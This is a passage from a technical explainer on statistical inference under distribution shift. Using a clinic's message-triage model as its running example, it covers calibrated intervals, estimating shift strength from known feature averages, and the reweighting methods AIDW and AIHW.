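This can produce implausibly narrow intervals. Suppose the four sites had given 80.3%, 80.0%, 79.8% and 79.9%, again with standard errors of one point. Then δ̂² is 0.05, and the calibrated interval is 80 ± 0.3 points, compared with ± 1.0 for the usual one. The four estimates happen to be closer together than is usual given their sampling errors. The theorem still holds, because unusually narrow intervals in some samples are offset by wide ones in others, but the clinic has no reason to report more precision than it would without a shift.

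The simple fix is to set δ to 1 whenever its estimate is lower. With this change and the same t quantile, the interval becomes 80 ± 1.6. Jeong and Rothenhäusler apply this floor in their analysis of the student data, and Zhang and Rothenhäusler do the equivalent by never letting the estimated strength of a shift fall below zero. The floor causes some overcoverage when the shift is weak or absent.

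### Estimators with different targets

If the estimators would still disagree with unlimited data from P, part of their disagreement comes from differences between their targets, and the procedure treats these differences as shift. In a simulation in the earlier version of the paper, Jeong and Rothenhäusler replaced one of eight valid regressions with one that did not adjust for the confounder. The estimates of δ were too high, and the intervals contained the true value more often than their stated level. Jeong and Rothenhäusler expect violations of the agreement assumption to make the intervals more conservative in general.

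The four sites could have the same problem. Perhaps nothing has shifted, and the model works better at the site with 84% accuracy than at the one with 75%. We cannot distinguish this from a random shift using only the four numbers. If the sites receive equal numbers of messages, 79.5% would still be a good estimate of overall accuracy, and a margin of 6.2 points would be much too wide.

But a wider interval is not always a safe one, because biased estimates also move its centre. Suppose accuracy in deployment is 80%, there is no shift, and the four estimates are 80%, 81%, 79% and 80%. Now add a bias of six points to some of them, starting from the left:

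| Estimates with the bias | Calibrated interval | Contains 80%? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 ± 1.3 | Yes |
| One | 81.5 ± 4.9 | Yes |
| Two | 83.0 ± 6.5 | Yes |
| Three | 84.5 ± 4.9 | Barely |
| All four | 86.0 ± 1.3 | No |

In the last row, the estimators share a bias that cancels from the differences between their estimates, so the interval is exactly as narrow as in the first row but six points too high. The agreement assumption fails here too, because it requires the estimators to agree on the correct value, not just with each other.

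The interval can miss the true value even if the bias affects only some of the estimators. Suppose four of ten equally weighted estimates are six points too high and the other six are exactly right. The average is 2.4 points too high, but the margin is only 2.2 points. By the same calculation, the interval misses the true value whenever four or more estimates share a large bias, however many estimates there are. Adding estimators narrows the interval even if several of the new ones share a flaw, which is another reason to fix a short list of dissimilar methods in advance.

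Jeong and Rothenhäusler offer a more cautious interval for an analyst who trusts one estimator more than the rest. It is centred on the trusted estimate and uses the others only to measure δ. In large samples, its coverage is at least 95% if the trusted estimator has the right target and the shift is random, even if the other estimators have different targets. If the clinic trusts the site with 78%, the remaining estimates of 84%, 81% and 75% give a δ̂² of 21. With 2 degrees of freedom, the t quantile is 4.30, and the interval is 78% ± 19.7 points.

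## Using known facts about the deployment population

An interval of ± 19.7 points is too wide to guide any decision at the clinic, mostly because only three other estimates were available to measure the shift. But even without labels, the staff know what share of their current messages come from new patients and what share arrive at night. If the archive's averages differ from these by more than sampling error would explain, the excess gives a second estimate of δ. This method needs only one estimator of accuracy, so it doesn't need the agreement assumption.

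### Estimating δ from known averages

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann start from the ordinary t-statistic. Let μₖ be the average of feature k in deployment, and let X̄ₖ and sₖ be its average and standard deviation in the n evaluation cases:

tₖ = (X̄ₖ − μₖ) / (sₖ / √n)

With no shift, tₖ² is about 1 on average. By the limit theorem in the previous section, a random shift multiplies the variance of every average by the same δ², so tₖ² is then about δ² on average. Each known feature gives one estimate of δ², and the mean over K features is steadier:

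δ̂² = (1/K) Σ tₖ²

Suppose the clinic's staff know of no particular change in their messages. They compare five features of the 1,600 evaluation messages with current figures:

| Feature of the message | Evaluation | Deployment | t | t² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a new patient | 20.00% | 18.80% | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Written in English | 80.00% | 82.90% | −2.9 | 8.41 |
| From a patient over 75 | 10.00% | 9.55% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
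| About medicines | 50.00% | 45.75% | 3.4 | 11.56 |
| Sent outside office hours | 36.00% | 38.52% | −2.1 | 4.41 |

The squares add up to 26.18, so δ̂² is 5.2. The standard error of the 82% score rises from 0.96 to 0.96 × √5.2, or 2.2 points. The t quantile with 5 degrees of freedom is 2.57, which gives a margin of 5.65 points. The clinic would report roughly 76% to 88%, an interval about three times as wide as the usual 82 ± 1.9. There are five degrees of freedom, not four, because the deployment averages are known, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate a centre.

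Without a shift, five uncorrelated features would produce squares this large in about one sample in 12,000. The strength of the shift is much less certain, with a 95% interval for δ² from 2 to 31. A larger evaluation set would not make δ̂² more precise. However large n is, each tₖ² varies around δ² like the square of a single normal draw. More features do help:

| Known features | Typical error in δ̂² | t quantile |
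|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141% | 12.71 |
| 2 | 100% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 63% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 45% | 2.23 |
| 20 | 32% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 20% | 2.01 |

These figures are for uncorrelated features. If two t-statistics have correlation ρ, their squares have correlation ρ², so five features with pairwise correlations of 0.7 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.49), or about 1.7, independent ones. An analyst can decorrelate the features first, as calibrated inference does with estimators. The t quantile also applies only if the features are unrelated to whether the model is right. If accuracy varies with a feature, the clinic should first adjust the score using the known average, then apply the interval to the remaining error.

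If the clinic computed its deployment averages from 10,000 unlabelled messages, those averages have sampling error. The error adds n/N, or 0.16, to the average squared t-statistic, and subtracting this amount lowers δ̂² from 5.2 to 5.1.

The list should exclude any feature that the clinic already corrects for by reweighting, such as message length. If the share of long messages had fallen from 80% to 50%, the t-statistic for message length would be 30, and its square would be 900. Averaging that with the other five squares would give a δ̂² of 154 and a margin of 29 points.

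Known averages can reveal some shifts that disagreement between estimators cannot. If the archive's patients are unusually easy to sort at all four sites, comparing their ages and topics with those of current patients can show it. Neither method would detect an outdated labelling guide, and the new rule on fevers would leave all five t-statistics unchanged.

Both methods estimate the same δ_dist², so an analyst can also use them together and compare the results. The five features give (5.2 − 1) / 1,600, or 0.0026, and the four sites in the previous section gave 0.0022. If the two estimates had been far apart, the clinic would have had reason to doubt the random-shift model, the agreement assumption or the known averages.

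### A test with hidden households

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann tested this method on a field experiment from Michigan. Before the August 2006 primary, some households received a letter that listed their neighbours' voting records and threatened to publicize who voted. Households averaged about two people, and people who live together tend to vote alike, so an analyst who treats household members as independent will overstate the precision of the results.

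The researchers removed the household identifiers, so the analysis could not correct for this directly. They also reassigned the treatment at random, which made the true effect zero. A valid p-value would then be below 0.05 in 5% of samples.

Because the letters were randomly assigned, receiving one had zero covariance in the population with anything people did before it arrived. The researchers had records of whether each person voted in five earlier elections, which gave them five covariances known to be zero. They used the sample covariances to estimate δ in random samples of about 1,200 households. About 11% of the naive p-values were below 0.05, compared with 6.5% of the calibrated ones.

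A δ² of about 1.5 would produce a rate of 11%. In households of two, that δ² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between members. The calibration removed most of the excess without any information about who lived with whom. Some of the remaining excess may come from correlations between a person's past votes, which make five records less informative than five independent ones.

Using past votes as the known facts probably helped, because they cluster within households much as the outcome does, so household membership inflates both by a similar factor. Sex would have been a poor choice, because many households consist of a man and a woman. Its covariance with the treatment would vary less than under independent sampling, and δ̂² could be below 1. The clinic should likewise prefer features that plausibly drift along with accuracy, such as topic or reading difficulty.

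### Predicting results at another site

The Michigan data came from one population with hidden correlations. *Beyond Reweighting*, by Ying Jin, Naoki Egami and Dominik Rothenhäusler, provides evidence about differences between populations. Published in final form in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2025, it uses data from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. Many Labs 1 had 36 sites and covered findings such as the effect of describing a choice as a gain or a loss. The Pipeline project tested hypotheses about moral judgment in 29 populations. Together, the projects supplied 680 studies at 65 sites, covering 25 hypotheses.

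For each hypothesis, the researchers took every pair of sites and treated one as the source and the other as the target. They predicted the target site's result using all the data from the source but only the participants' characteristics from the target, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, and then compared the prediction with the actual result. Since nobody knows the true effect at any site, they built prediction intervals that allow for sampling error at both sites and should contain the target site's estimate 95% of the time.

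Intervals that assumed no shift contained the target's estimate too rarely. Coverage stayed below 95% after adjusting for participants' characteristics, both with entropy balancing, which reweights the source participants until their average characteristics match the target's, and with a doubly robust estimator, which combines weights with a model of the outcome. Coverage was sometimes lower than with no adjustment, because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Adjustment also did not reliably bring the source's estimate closer to the target's.

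### Measuring the two parts of a shift

The gap between two sites can include both covariate shift and conditional shift. Let ψ be the quantity whose average is θ, so that at the clinic ψ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let g(x) be the average of ψ among evaluation cases with features x. Then

θ(P) − θ(P′) = {E_P[g(X)] − E_P′[g(X)]} + E_P[ψ − g(X)]

where E_P is an average over the target distribution and E_P′ an average over the sampling distribution. The term in braces is the effect of the covariate shift, and the last term is the effect of the conditional shift. When long messages fall from 80% to 50%, the first is −7.5 points. If deployment accuracy is 73%, the second is −1.5 points.

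Jin and colleagues measure the strength of each shift in standard deviations:

Conditional shift: C = E_P[ψ − g(X)] / sd_P′(ψ − g(X))

Covariate shift: V = √( (1/L) Σ (E_P[Xₗ] − E_P′[Xₗ])² / Var_P′(Xₗ) )

The sum runs over L uncorrelated features. In the example, C is −0.015 / 0.371, or −0.04, and V for message length alone is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. When the deployment averages are known exactly, V² is δ̂²/n, so V contains the same information as the squared t-statistics. For the clinic's five features, V is √(5.2 / 1,600), or 0.057.

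Dividing by standard deviations can reverse which of the two shifts looks larger. Suppose the share of new patients doubles from 20% to 40%, but the model's accuracy differs by only one point between new and returning patients. This covariate shift is large, at 0.5 standard deviations, but changes accuracy by only 0.2 points. A conditional shift of 0.05 standard deviations changes accuracy by 1.9 points, nearly ten times as much, even though it is a tenth of the size in standard deviations.

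Earlier comparisons used unstandardized effects, which made conditional shift look dominant. Jin and colleagues cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which changes in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. Characteristics that hardly predict the outcome explain little of any gap, however much they differ between sites.

The usual way to put the covariate effect on the same scale is to divide it by the standard deviation of g(X). In social science this standard deviation can be close to zero, which makes the ratio unstable. V avoids this instability by averaging over the features themselves, whether or not they predict the outcome. When the researchers tried measures that lacked either the standardization or this stabilizing step, the covariate shift no longer predicted the conditional shift, or the intervals became much wider.

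With these measures, V was larger than the absolute value of C for most pairs of sites in both projects. An analyst who sees only the inputs at a new site can therefore use V as a rough upper limit on the unobserved conditional shift. Pairs with one site in the United States and one elsewhere tended to differ more on both measures than pairs within the United States.

### Prediction intervals from covariate shift

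To turn this limit into an interval, start from θ̂_w, the source estimate reweighted to the target's characteristics, and ŝ, the estimated standard deviation of ψ − g(X):

θ̂_w ± V × ŝ

Across the two projects, these intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals did too, but were much wider because they allow for the most damaging conditional shift of a given size. Jin and colleagues set that size using the shifts observed between sites, which an analyst with no outcomes from the target could not do.

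Worst-case intervals are so wide because they have to allow for errors that a random assignment of weights would almost never produce. In the clinic example, the random-shift model from the previous section had 400 cells, with half the weights expected to be 0.5 and half 1.5, and the shift typically moved accuracy by about one point. If an adversary assigned the same weights and gave 1.5 to every message that the model gets wrong, the measured accuracy would fall by nine points, from 82% to 73%.

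Results from other experiments at the same sites can shorten the intervals. The researchers computed the ratio C/V for some of the hypotheses, took its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, and used them in place of −1 and 1 for the remaining hypotheses. Coverage was close to 95%, and the intervals were nearly as short as those calibrated with the true ratios. The clinic could do something similar if it had used another model, such as one that routes messages to departments, and later learned how accurate that model was at each site.

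### Why covariate shift can bound conditional shift

The random-shift model offers an explanation for this pattern. Suppose the source and target sites have n and N participants. By the limit theorem, the squared difference in any one standardized feature is on average

1/n + 1/N + δ_dist²

and C² is on average

1/n + 1/N + R × δ_dist²

R is the fraction of the variance of ψ − g(X) that depends on who the participants are, including their unmeasured characteristics. Since R cannot exceed 1, the conditional shift tends to be no stronger than the covariate shift.

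In a randomized experiment R can be far below 1, because the experimenters set the share of people who are treated and that share doesn't change. If half the participants are treated, ψ is twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for an untreated person, and its average is the treatment effect. Suppose outcomes have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 1. The variance of ψ is then about 4, and most of it comes from the random assignment. If the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the measured features explain none of that variation, R is 0.25 / 4, or about 0.06.

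Even so, the inequality does not by itself guarantee 95% coverage. With 100 participants at each site, an R of 0.06 and many features, the model implies:

| δ_dist² | Typical covariate shift | Typical conditional shift | Coverage of θ̂_w ± V × ŝ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 68% |
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 92% |
| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 97% |

The intervals reach 95% coverage only if the covariate shift is about twice as strong as the conditional shift. This was evidently true for most of the psychology hypotheses, but it may not hold for other sites and experiments. The researchers also suggest 0.75 times a normal quantile as a reasonable multiplier for a given confidence level, which gives 1.47 × V × ŝ at 95%.

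Model evaluations usually have no randomized treatment. Whether a fixed model sorts a message correctly depends on the message and the right answer, and both can drift, so R is 1. If the clinic's five features explain almost none of the variation in accuracy, the formula gives 82 ± 2.2 points. Under the random-shift model, that interval has only 64% coverage. The clinic needs to use the t quantile as the multiplier, which gives the same margin of ±5.65 points computed earlier.

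### Where covariate shift is a poor guide

Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like these projects, in which sites try to follow one protocol but differ in many small, unintended ways. Pipeline laboratories were invited because they had access to people in whom theory predicted the original finding would recur. Many Labs 1 laboratories volunteered and did not need such access. Neither project's organizers deliberately had one site recruit students and another recruit middle-aged people.

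The researchers repeated the analysis on 13 panels of participants, covering four hypotheses, that another team had chosen because it expected them to differ. V again exceeded the absolute value of C for most pairs, but by a much larger factor. Intervals with multipliers of −1 and 1 had adequate coverage but were far wider than necessary, and calibrating the multipliers on some of the panels made the intervals much shorter. Jin and colleagues suggest that choosing panels this way increased differences in measured characteristics more than differences in unmeasured ones.

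Deliberate choices can also lower V. If recruiters make the measured characteristics identical at every site, V is zero even if the unmeasured ones differ. The clinic would have this problem if it used quotas to make its evaluation set match deployment on all five features. Every t-statistic would be zero, and with δ set to its floor of 1, the margin would be only 2.5 points, but the messages within each quota could still have drifted as much as before. An evaluator therefore has to measure the shift with features that were not used to choose the cases.

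The theory does not cover changes to the procedure itself, such as the clinic's new rule on fevers. If sites use different materials or define the outcome differently, the estimates may no longer refer to the same quantity.

### Using summaries from deployment

Sometimes an evaluator has summaries from deployment but no individual records. A retail chain, for example, may have every sale from its own shop but only aggregate reports from its franchises. Zhang and Rothenhäusler designed SAGE, the partial update described in the previous section, for this situation. They prove that, in large samples under the random-shift model, entropy balancing is equivalent to taking a full step towards the summaries.

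A full step can go too far. Take the simplest case, a model that predicts only an average, and let γ be the fraction of the distance it moves. If r people contributed to the summary, the expected squared error, in units of the outcome's variance, is

(1 − γ)² × (1/n + δ_dist²) + γ²/r

With 1,600 archived cases, a δ_dist² of 0.0026 and a summary of 200 people, the error is 0.0033 with no update and 0.0050 with a full step. The best step, 0.40, reduces the error to 0.0020. Any step shorter than twice the best one improves on no update, so a rough estimate of the shift's strength is good enough here. The estimate's accuracy depends on how many separate summaries are available, and SAGE's confidence intervals are valid only when there are many.

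### Weighting several sources

The same reasoning can show whether another dataset is worth adding. *Data quality or data quantity?* (Zhang and Rothenhäusler, 2025) defines a data usefulness coefficient, the fraction by which a new dataset would reduce a model's excess error in deployment. The paper assumes that the deployment distribution and every source distribution are random perturbations of one underlying distribution, so covariate averages are enough to estimate the coefficient without first collecting outcomes.

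If the clinic has r recent labels and considers adding n archived ones, the coefficient is

(1/r) / (1/r + 1/n + δ_dist²)

With 200 recent labels and 1,600 archived ones, the archived labels would get 89% of the weight in the combined estimate if there were no shift. With a δ_dist² of 0.0026 they get 60%, and even an unlimited archive would raise that only to 65%.

With several sources, each should get a weight in inverse proportion to 1/n + δ_dist², provided that their shifts are independent. Suppose the clinic has no recent labels, but a neighbouring clinic offers 6,400 labelled messages whose covariate averages imply a δ_dist² of 0.01:

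| How the clinic combines the archives | Weight on its own | Weight on the neighbour's | Typical error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own archive only | 100% | 0% | 2.2 points |
| In proportion to size | 20% | 80% | 3.1 points |
| By inverse variance | 76% | 24% | 1.9 points |

Pooling all the messages as one dataset would make the estimate worse than ignoring the neighbour's messages. The gain from optimal weighting also depends on the two archives having drifted in different ways. If their shifts had a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because both archives are from last year, the best weight on the neighbour's data would fall from 24% to 3%. The coefficient accounts for this by measuring what a new source adds to the existing data. A source close to deployment can be nearly useless if it deviates in the same way as an existing one.

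Cost matters as well, since good data are often more expensive. Zhang and Rothenhäusler discuss a choice between a cheap, shifted source and a better one that costs four times as much per case. Suppose the clinic could label archived messages for one unit each and recent ones for four, with a budget of 2,000 units and no labels yet:

| Plan | Archived labels | Recent labels | Typical error in accuracy |
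|---|---|---|---|
| Archive only | 2,000 | 0 | 2.2 points |
| Recent only | 0 | 500 | 1.7 points |
| Best mixture | 378 | 405 | 1.6 points |

At these prices, the clinic should stop labelling the archive after 378 messages, when sampling and the shift contribute equally to its error. Spending the rest of the budget on recent messages also gives some protection if the shift is not random.

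## Testing whether the shift is random, and what happens when it is not

Calibrated inference uses the differences between estimates to gauge how far their average may be from the true value. But a shift can also move all the estimates together, which leaves the differences unchanged. The random-shift model accounts for this by assuming that, relative to sampling error, the shared movement is about as large as the differences suggest. When that assumption is wrong, a nominal 95% interval can miss the true value more than half the time.

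### How coverage can fall to 49%

Suppose an analyst has K uncorrelated estimates, each with an ordinary standard error of s. Let δ_c be the factor by which the shift inflates the error of their average, and δ_d the factor by which it inflates the differences between them. The typical error of the average is

δ_c × s / √K

The analyst cannot observe δ_c, and the spread of the estimates reveals only δ_d. With many estimators, the margin of the calibrated interval is therefore

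1.96 × δ_d × s / √K

If the error of the average is normal, the interval contains the true value with probability

P(|Z| ≤ 1.96 × δ_d / δ_c)

where Z is a standard normal draw. Under a random shift, δ_c and δ_d are equal and the probability is 95%. If δ_c is 3 and δ_d is 1, it is P(|Z| ≤ 0.653), or 49%. The analyst gets no warning, because the estimates agree as well as they would with no shift at all.

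| δ_c / δ_d | Coverage with many estimators | Coverage with four estimators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 88% |
| 2 | 67% | 79% |
| 3 | 49% | 63% |
| 5 | 30% | 43% |

Coverage is better with four estimators only because the t quantile makes the interval wider. Adding estimators removes this extra width but provides no information about the shared movement.

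A modest shift can produce a ratio of 3. Each of the clinic's four sites has a standard error of one point, so their average has a standard error of 0.5. If the shift typically moves all four sites together by 1.4 points, the typical error of the average rises to √(0.5² + 1.4²), or 1.5 points, and δ_c is 3. With ten times as many archived messages, the same shift would make δ_c about 9, and coverage would fall from 63% to 25%.

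The first row of the table shows the opposite error. Jeong and Rothenhäusler warn that their intervals can cover too often or too rarely when a shift affects some parts of the distribution more than others. For example, the mix of messages might drift while the model's accuracy on each kind of message stays fixed. If accuracy depends only on message length, a shift with a δ_dist² of 0.0025 then typically moves overall accuracy by 0.5 points. The random-shift model would imply 1.9 points because it assumes everything can drift.

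Known averages have the same weakness, because the analyst infers the change in accuracy from changes in other features. If the shift inflates the error in accuracy three times as much as the errors in five known averages, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value 57% of the time.

### A missing type of request

Suppose that after collecting its archive, the clinic adds a button that lets patients dictate their messages. Dictated messages soon make up 30% of the total. Hesitations and repetitions in the transcripts resemble signs of distress, so the model marks as urgent all the dictated messages that really are urgent, but also two-thirds of those that are not. If 10% of them are urgent, the model is right on 40% of dictated messages. It is still right on 82% of typed ones. Accuracy in deployment is

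0.7 × 82% + 0.3 × 40% = 69.4%

The clinic had calculated an interval of 82 ± 5.7 points from its five measured features. The true figure is almost seven points below the bottom of that interval.

If all kinds of patients use the button equally, the five features won't show that anything has changed. Dictated messages then include the usual shares of new patients, English speakers, patients over 75, questions about medicines and messages sent outside office hours, so all five deployment averages and the estimate of δ stay the same.

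This shift violates the symmetry assumption, which requires events that are equally likely in deployment to vary equally under the shift. About 30% of messages might arrive on a Monday or Tuesday, and that share is nearly the same in the archive. Dictated messages also make up 30% of deployment messages, but the archive has none, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. A random shift with a δ_dist² of 0.0025 typically moves an average by 0.05 standard deviations, so this difference is 13 times what such a shift typically produces.

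Reweighting cannot help either, because the archive contains no dictated messages. The clinic needs new labels. A random sample of 200 current messages would give an estimate near 69%, with a margin of 6.4 points. If the staff already know about the button, they can reduce the margin to about 3.6 points by labelling 200 dictated messages instead and combining the result with the accuracy measured on the archive's typed messages. This smaller margin already allows for random drift among the typed messages.

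### Quantile plots

An analyst can check for some systematic shifts by comparing many features at once. With n evaluation cases and N deployment cases, the standardized difference for feature k is

z_k = (evaluation average − deployment average) / (s_k × √(1/n + 1/N))

where s_k is the feature's standard deviation. In a quantile plot like those described earlier, a random shift should put these differences near a straight line with a slope of

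√(1 + δ_dist² / (1/n + 1/N))

For the clinic, with 1,600 archived messages, 10,000 current ones and a δ_dist² of 0.0025, the expected slope is 2.1. (This is the previous section's 0.0026, corrected for sampling error in the deployment averages.)

A systematic shift in a few features bends the line at its ends. Suppose the clinic records 40 uncorrelated features, including message length. Under the random shift, the most extreme difference in either direction should be around 4.5. If the share of long messages has fallen from 80% to 50%, the difference for message length is 28. Several such features, some rising and some falling, would give the plot an S shape.

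Zhang and Rothenhäusler found both patterns. Besides the store sales and blood-lead surveys described earlier, they plotted data on Medicare payments to hospitals, with California as the source and other states as targets. Most points were consistent with a random shift, but the tails curved away from the line. Zhang and Rothenhäusler suggest that models combining random shifts with a structured component may describe such data better.

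The random-shift model can still be useful when the line is bent. Zhang and Rothenhäusler trained a neural network on the California payments, then used the random-shift model to decide how far to adjust the network towards summaries from seven Midwestern states. The adjustment reduced the squared error by 26–39% in Michigan, Minnesota and Wisconsin, and made little difference in Missouri and Indiana. A rough estimate of the shift's strength is enough for such adjustments, but intervals need a more accurate one because their coverage depends directly on δ_c / δ_d.

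In theory, any function can serve as a feature, but Jeong and Rothenhäusler recommend choosing features on which a close match matters, such as characteristics known to predict the outcome.

The features should also be roughly uncorrelated, because correlated features move together and can bend or flatten the plot by chance. Analysts can transform them into uncorrelated combinations, but an outlying point then represents a mixture of features, which is harder to interpret. The plot needs many points too, because the clinic's five points could fall near a line by chance, and they would look the same with or without the dictated messages.

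### Flagging features that moved too far

Judging a plot by eye is subjective. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, propose a numerical rule. In its simplest form, the analyst computes

T_k = |evaluation average − deployment average| / (s_k × √(1/n + 1/N + δ_dist²))

for each of M features, and flags the random-shift model if the largest T_k exceeds

Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.025/M)

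where Φ⁻¹ is the standard normal quantile function. The three terms under the square root are the sampling error in the evaluation average, the sampling error in the deployment average, and the movement expected from a random shift. An ordinary t-test leaves out the third term, so with enough data it would flag even harmless random drift.

The threshold depends on M because an analyst who checks many features will find a large difference somewhere by chance. Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of features, a Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any false flag at about 5% or below:

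| Features checked | Threshold | Chance of a false flag if the analyst used 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 5% |
| 5 | 2.58 | 23% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 64% |
| 100 | 3.48 | 99% |

The last column assumes that the features are independent.

To use the rule, the analyst needs a value for δ_dist². Jin and Rothenhäusler estimate it from L functions of the features, by finding the value at which the squared standardized differences average 1:

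(1/L) Σ (difference_ℓ)² / [(1/N + δ_dist²) × v_ℓ + (1/n) × v′_ℓ] = 1

Here v_ℓ and v′_ℓ are the variances of function ℓ in deployment and evaluation. The left side falls as δ_dist² rises, so repeatedly halving a range can find the solution. If the left side is already below 1 when δ_dist² is zero, the estimate is zero. Their software uses four functions of each standardized feature r: r, r², sin(r) and cos(r). These can detect changes in a feature's spread and shape as well as its mean, and computing them requires no outcomes from deployment.

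Using the same few features for the estimate and the test can hide a systematic shift. Suppose the clinic adds message length to its five features. If it estimates δ_dist² from the original five, it gets 0.0025, and T for length is 0.75 / 0.057, or 13, far above the threshold of 2.64 for six features. But if it includes length in the estimate, δ_dist² rises to 0.096, T falls to 2.4, and the rule flags nothing.

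If the squared values of T average 1 over M features, no value of T can exceed √M. With seven or fewer features, √M is below the threshold, so the rule cannot flag a shift, however large. If three features have shifted by equally large amounts, the rule needs about 30 features in total to flag any of them. An evaluator with a short list should leave out the tested feature when estimating δ_dist². An estimate from five features is itself uncertain, so a t quantile of about 4.2 is a safer threshold than 2.64, but the T value for length easily exceeds both.

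The rule also misses small systematic shifts. With six features and a δ_dist² of 0.0025, the clinic would flag a feature that moved by 0.15 standard deviations only half the time. In accuracy, a shift of that size would be nearly six percentage points.

#### Checking again after a correction

Once the clinic has identified length as a systematic shift, it can correct for length and test the remaining features. Jin and Rothenhäusler call the set of systematically shifted features D. For each feature outside D, the analyst subtracts the value predicted from D, reweights the evaluation cases to match deployment on D, and compares the average remainder between evaluation and deployment.

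For example, suppose 55% of long messages and 30% of short ones in the archive are about medicines, for an overall share of 50%. If half the messages in deployment are short, the share should fall to 42.5% for that reason alone. The actual share is 45.75%, which is 4.25 points below the archive's share but 3.25 points above the share expected after correcting for message length. The standard error, including the random shift, is 2.8 points. T is therefore 1.1, and the clinic has no reason to add medicines to D.

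A flag doesn't identify a cause, because either the flagged feature or a correlated one may have shifted systematically. Relying on the absence of a flag is a more serious problem, because the clinic can test only the features it measures. If nobody records which messages are dictated, the test can't flag dictation at any threshold.

Recording this feature might not be enough either, because every archived message has the value zero for "dictated", and Jin and Rothenhäusler's selection software excludes features that are nearly constant in the evaluation data. The clinic therefore needs a separate, simpler check that lists the categories that occur in deployment but rarely or never in the archive.

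### Reweighting the systematic part

Jin and Rothenhäusler use the same division to correct the estimate. They describe the path from evaluation to deployment as a systematic shift in the distribution of the features in D, followed by a random shift of the kind already described. They treat the systematic shift as a bias to correct by reweighting, and the random shift as extra variance.

#### With a random shift only

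If D is empty, reweighting individual cases does more harm than good. The weights would follow random fluctuations in the features, which makes the estimate noisier and does not remove the random shift in outcomes. *Augmented Inverse Distance Weighting* (AIDW) instead combines whole datasets. Let Y be 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let Q(x) be a prediction of Y from the features, fitted on the evaluation data. The estimate is the sum of three parts:

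- the average of Y − Q(x) over the evaluation cases
- α times the average of Q(x) over the evaluation cases
- (1 − α) times the average of Q(x) over the deployment cases

The first part corrects errors in the prediction model. The other two combine the predictions for both datasets, and the variance is smallest when

α = (1/N) / (1/n + 1/N + δ_dist²)

Suppose the clinic has features for only 200 current messages, and the average prediction is 82% for the archive and 80% for the current messages. With no shift, α would be 0.89 and the estimate 81.8%. With a δ_dist² of 0.0025, α would be 0.62 and the estimate 81.2%. With the same δ_dist² and 10,000 current messages, α would be 0.03, so the clinic would rely almost entirely on the current mix.

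Jin and Rothenhäusler compare AIDW with weights that make the evaluation features match the deployment features exactly. They favour the weights by assuming that the matched features include everything needed to predict the average outcome. Under a purely random shift, the weighted estimate still has a larger variance whenever the weights are unequal. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, and exact matching also copies all the sampling noise in the deployment features.

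AIDW cannot remove the part of the shift that the features don't predict. In the clinic's archive, length explains only 7% of the variance in whether the model is right, so even a perfect adjustment for length would leave the other 93%. AIDW would mainly give the clinic a more realistic interval.

#### With both kinds of shift

*Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (AIHW) adds weights for the systematic part:

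1. Choose D from knowledge of what changed, or by screening the features.
2. Estimate a weight w for each evaluation case, using only the features in D.
3. Fit two predictions of the outcome: Q from all the features, and Q_D from those in D.
4. Estimate δ_dist² from what remains of the other features after subtracting the part that D predicts.
5. Combine the predictions as m = λQ + (1 − λ)Q_D, where λ = (w/n + δ_dist²) / (w/n + δ_dist² + 1/N).
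6. Average w × (Y − m) over the evaluation cases, and add the average of m over the deployment cases.

In the second step, an ordinary classifier would also pick up the random part of the shift. Jin and Rothenhäusler therefore first estimate weights from all the features, then regress the logarithms of these weights on the features in D and keep only the predicted values, which averages out much of the random variation. They also rescale the weights to average 1 and cap extreme ones.

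At the clinic, D contains only message length. The weights are 0.625 for long messages and 2.5 for short ones, as before. If no other feature predicts accuracy, the estimate is the familiar 74.5%. Its variance has three parts:

| Source of error | Variance, in squared points |
|---|---|
| Sampling the archive, including the effect of the weights | 2.06 |
| Sampling the current messages | 0.02 |
| Random shift | 4.36 |

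The total is 6.44, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval of 74.5 ± 5.0. Without the random shift, the margin would be ± 2.8. Both margins use the normal multiplier of 1.96, as Jin and Rothenhäusler do. If the clinic has only five features for estimating δ_dist², the t quantile is safer and gives ± 6.5.

The theory requires all the true weights to lie between two fixed positive limits. AIHW therefore cannot correct for the dictated messages, whose weight would be infinite.

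#### Steps without a guarantee

Jin and Rothenhäusler prove that AIHW gives approximately normal estimates when D is fixed in advance and the fitted predictions and weights are accurate enough. The proof does not account for the error that choosing D with the same data adds. They advise treating the practical tools for estimating δ_dist², choosing D and estimating the weights as heuristic.

There are two heuristic rules for choosing D. The first fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the standardized differences and selects the group with the larger squared differences. The second selects each feature whose difference is too large for sampling and random shift together to explain, at a significance level the user sets. Unlike the diagnostic rule, the second rule does not automatically correct for the number of features. If it selects nothing, the software takes the three features with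 the largest differences. An evaluator who believes the shift is purely random should therefore use AIDW directly.

In their simulations, these shortcuts did little harm. With 10 features, three of which had shifted systematically, AIHW had similar errors whether the software chose D or the researchers supplied it. The coverage of intervals that ignored the random shift fell as that shift grew, even when the estimates were about as accurate.

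AIDW had the opposite problem when part of the shift was systematic. Its estimate of δ_dist² included the systematic shift, which made its intervals much too wide. A systematic shift in measured features therefore tends to inflate the estimate of δ_dist² and widen the interval. If the shift is in a feature the evaluator doesn't measure, such as dictation, the interval can stay narrow and be wrong.

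### Results on three data sets

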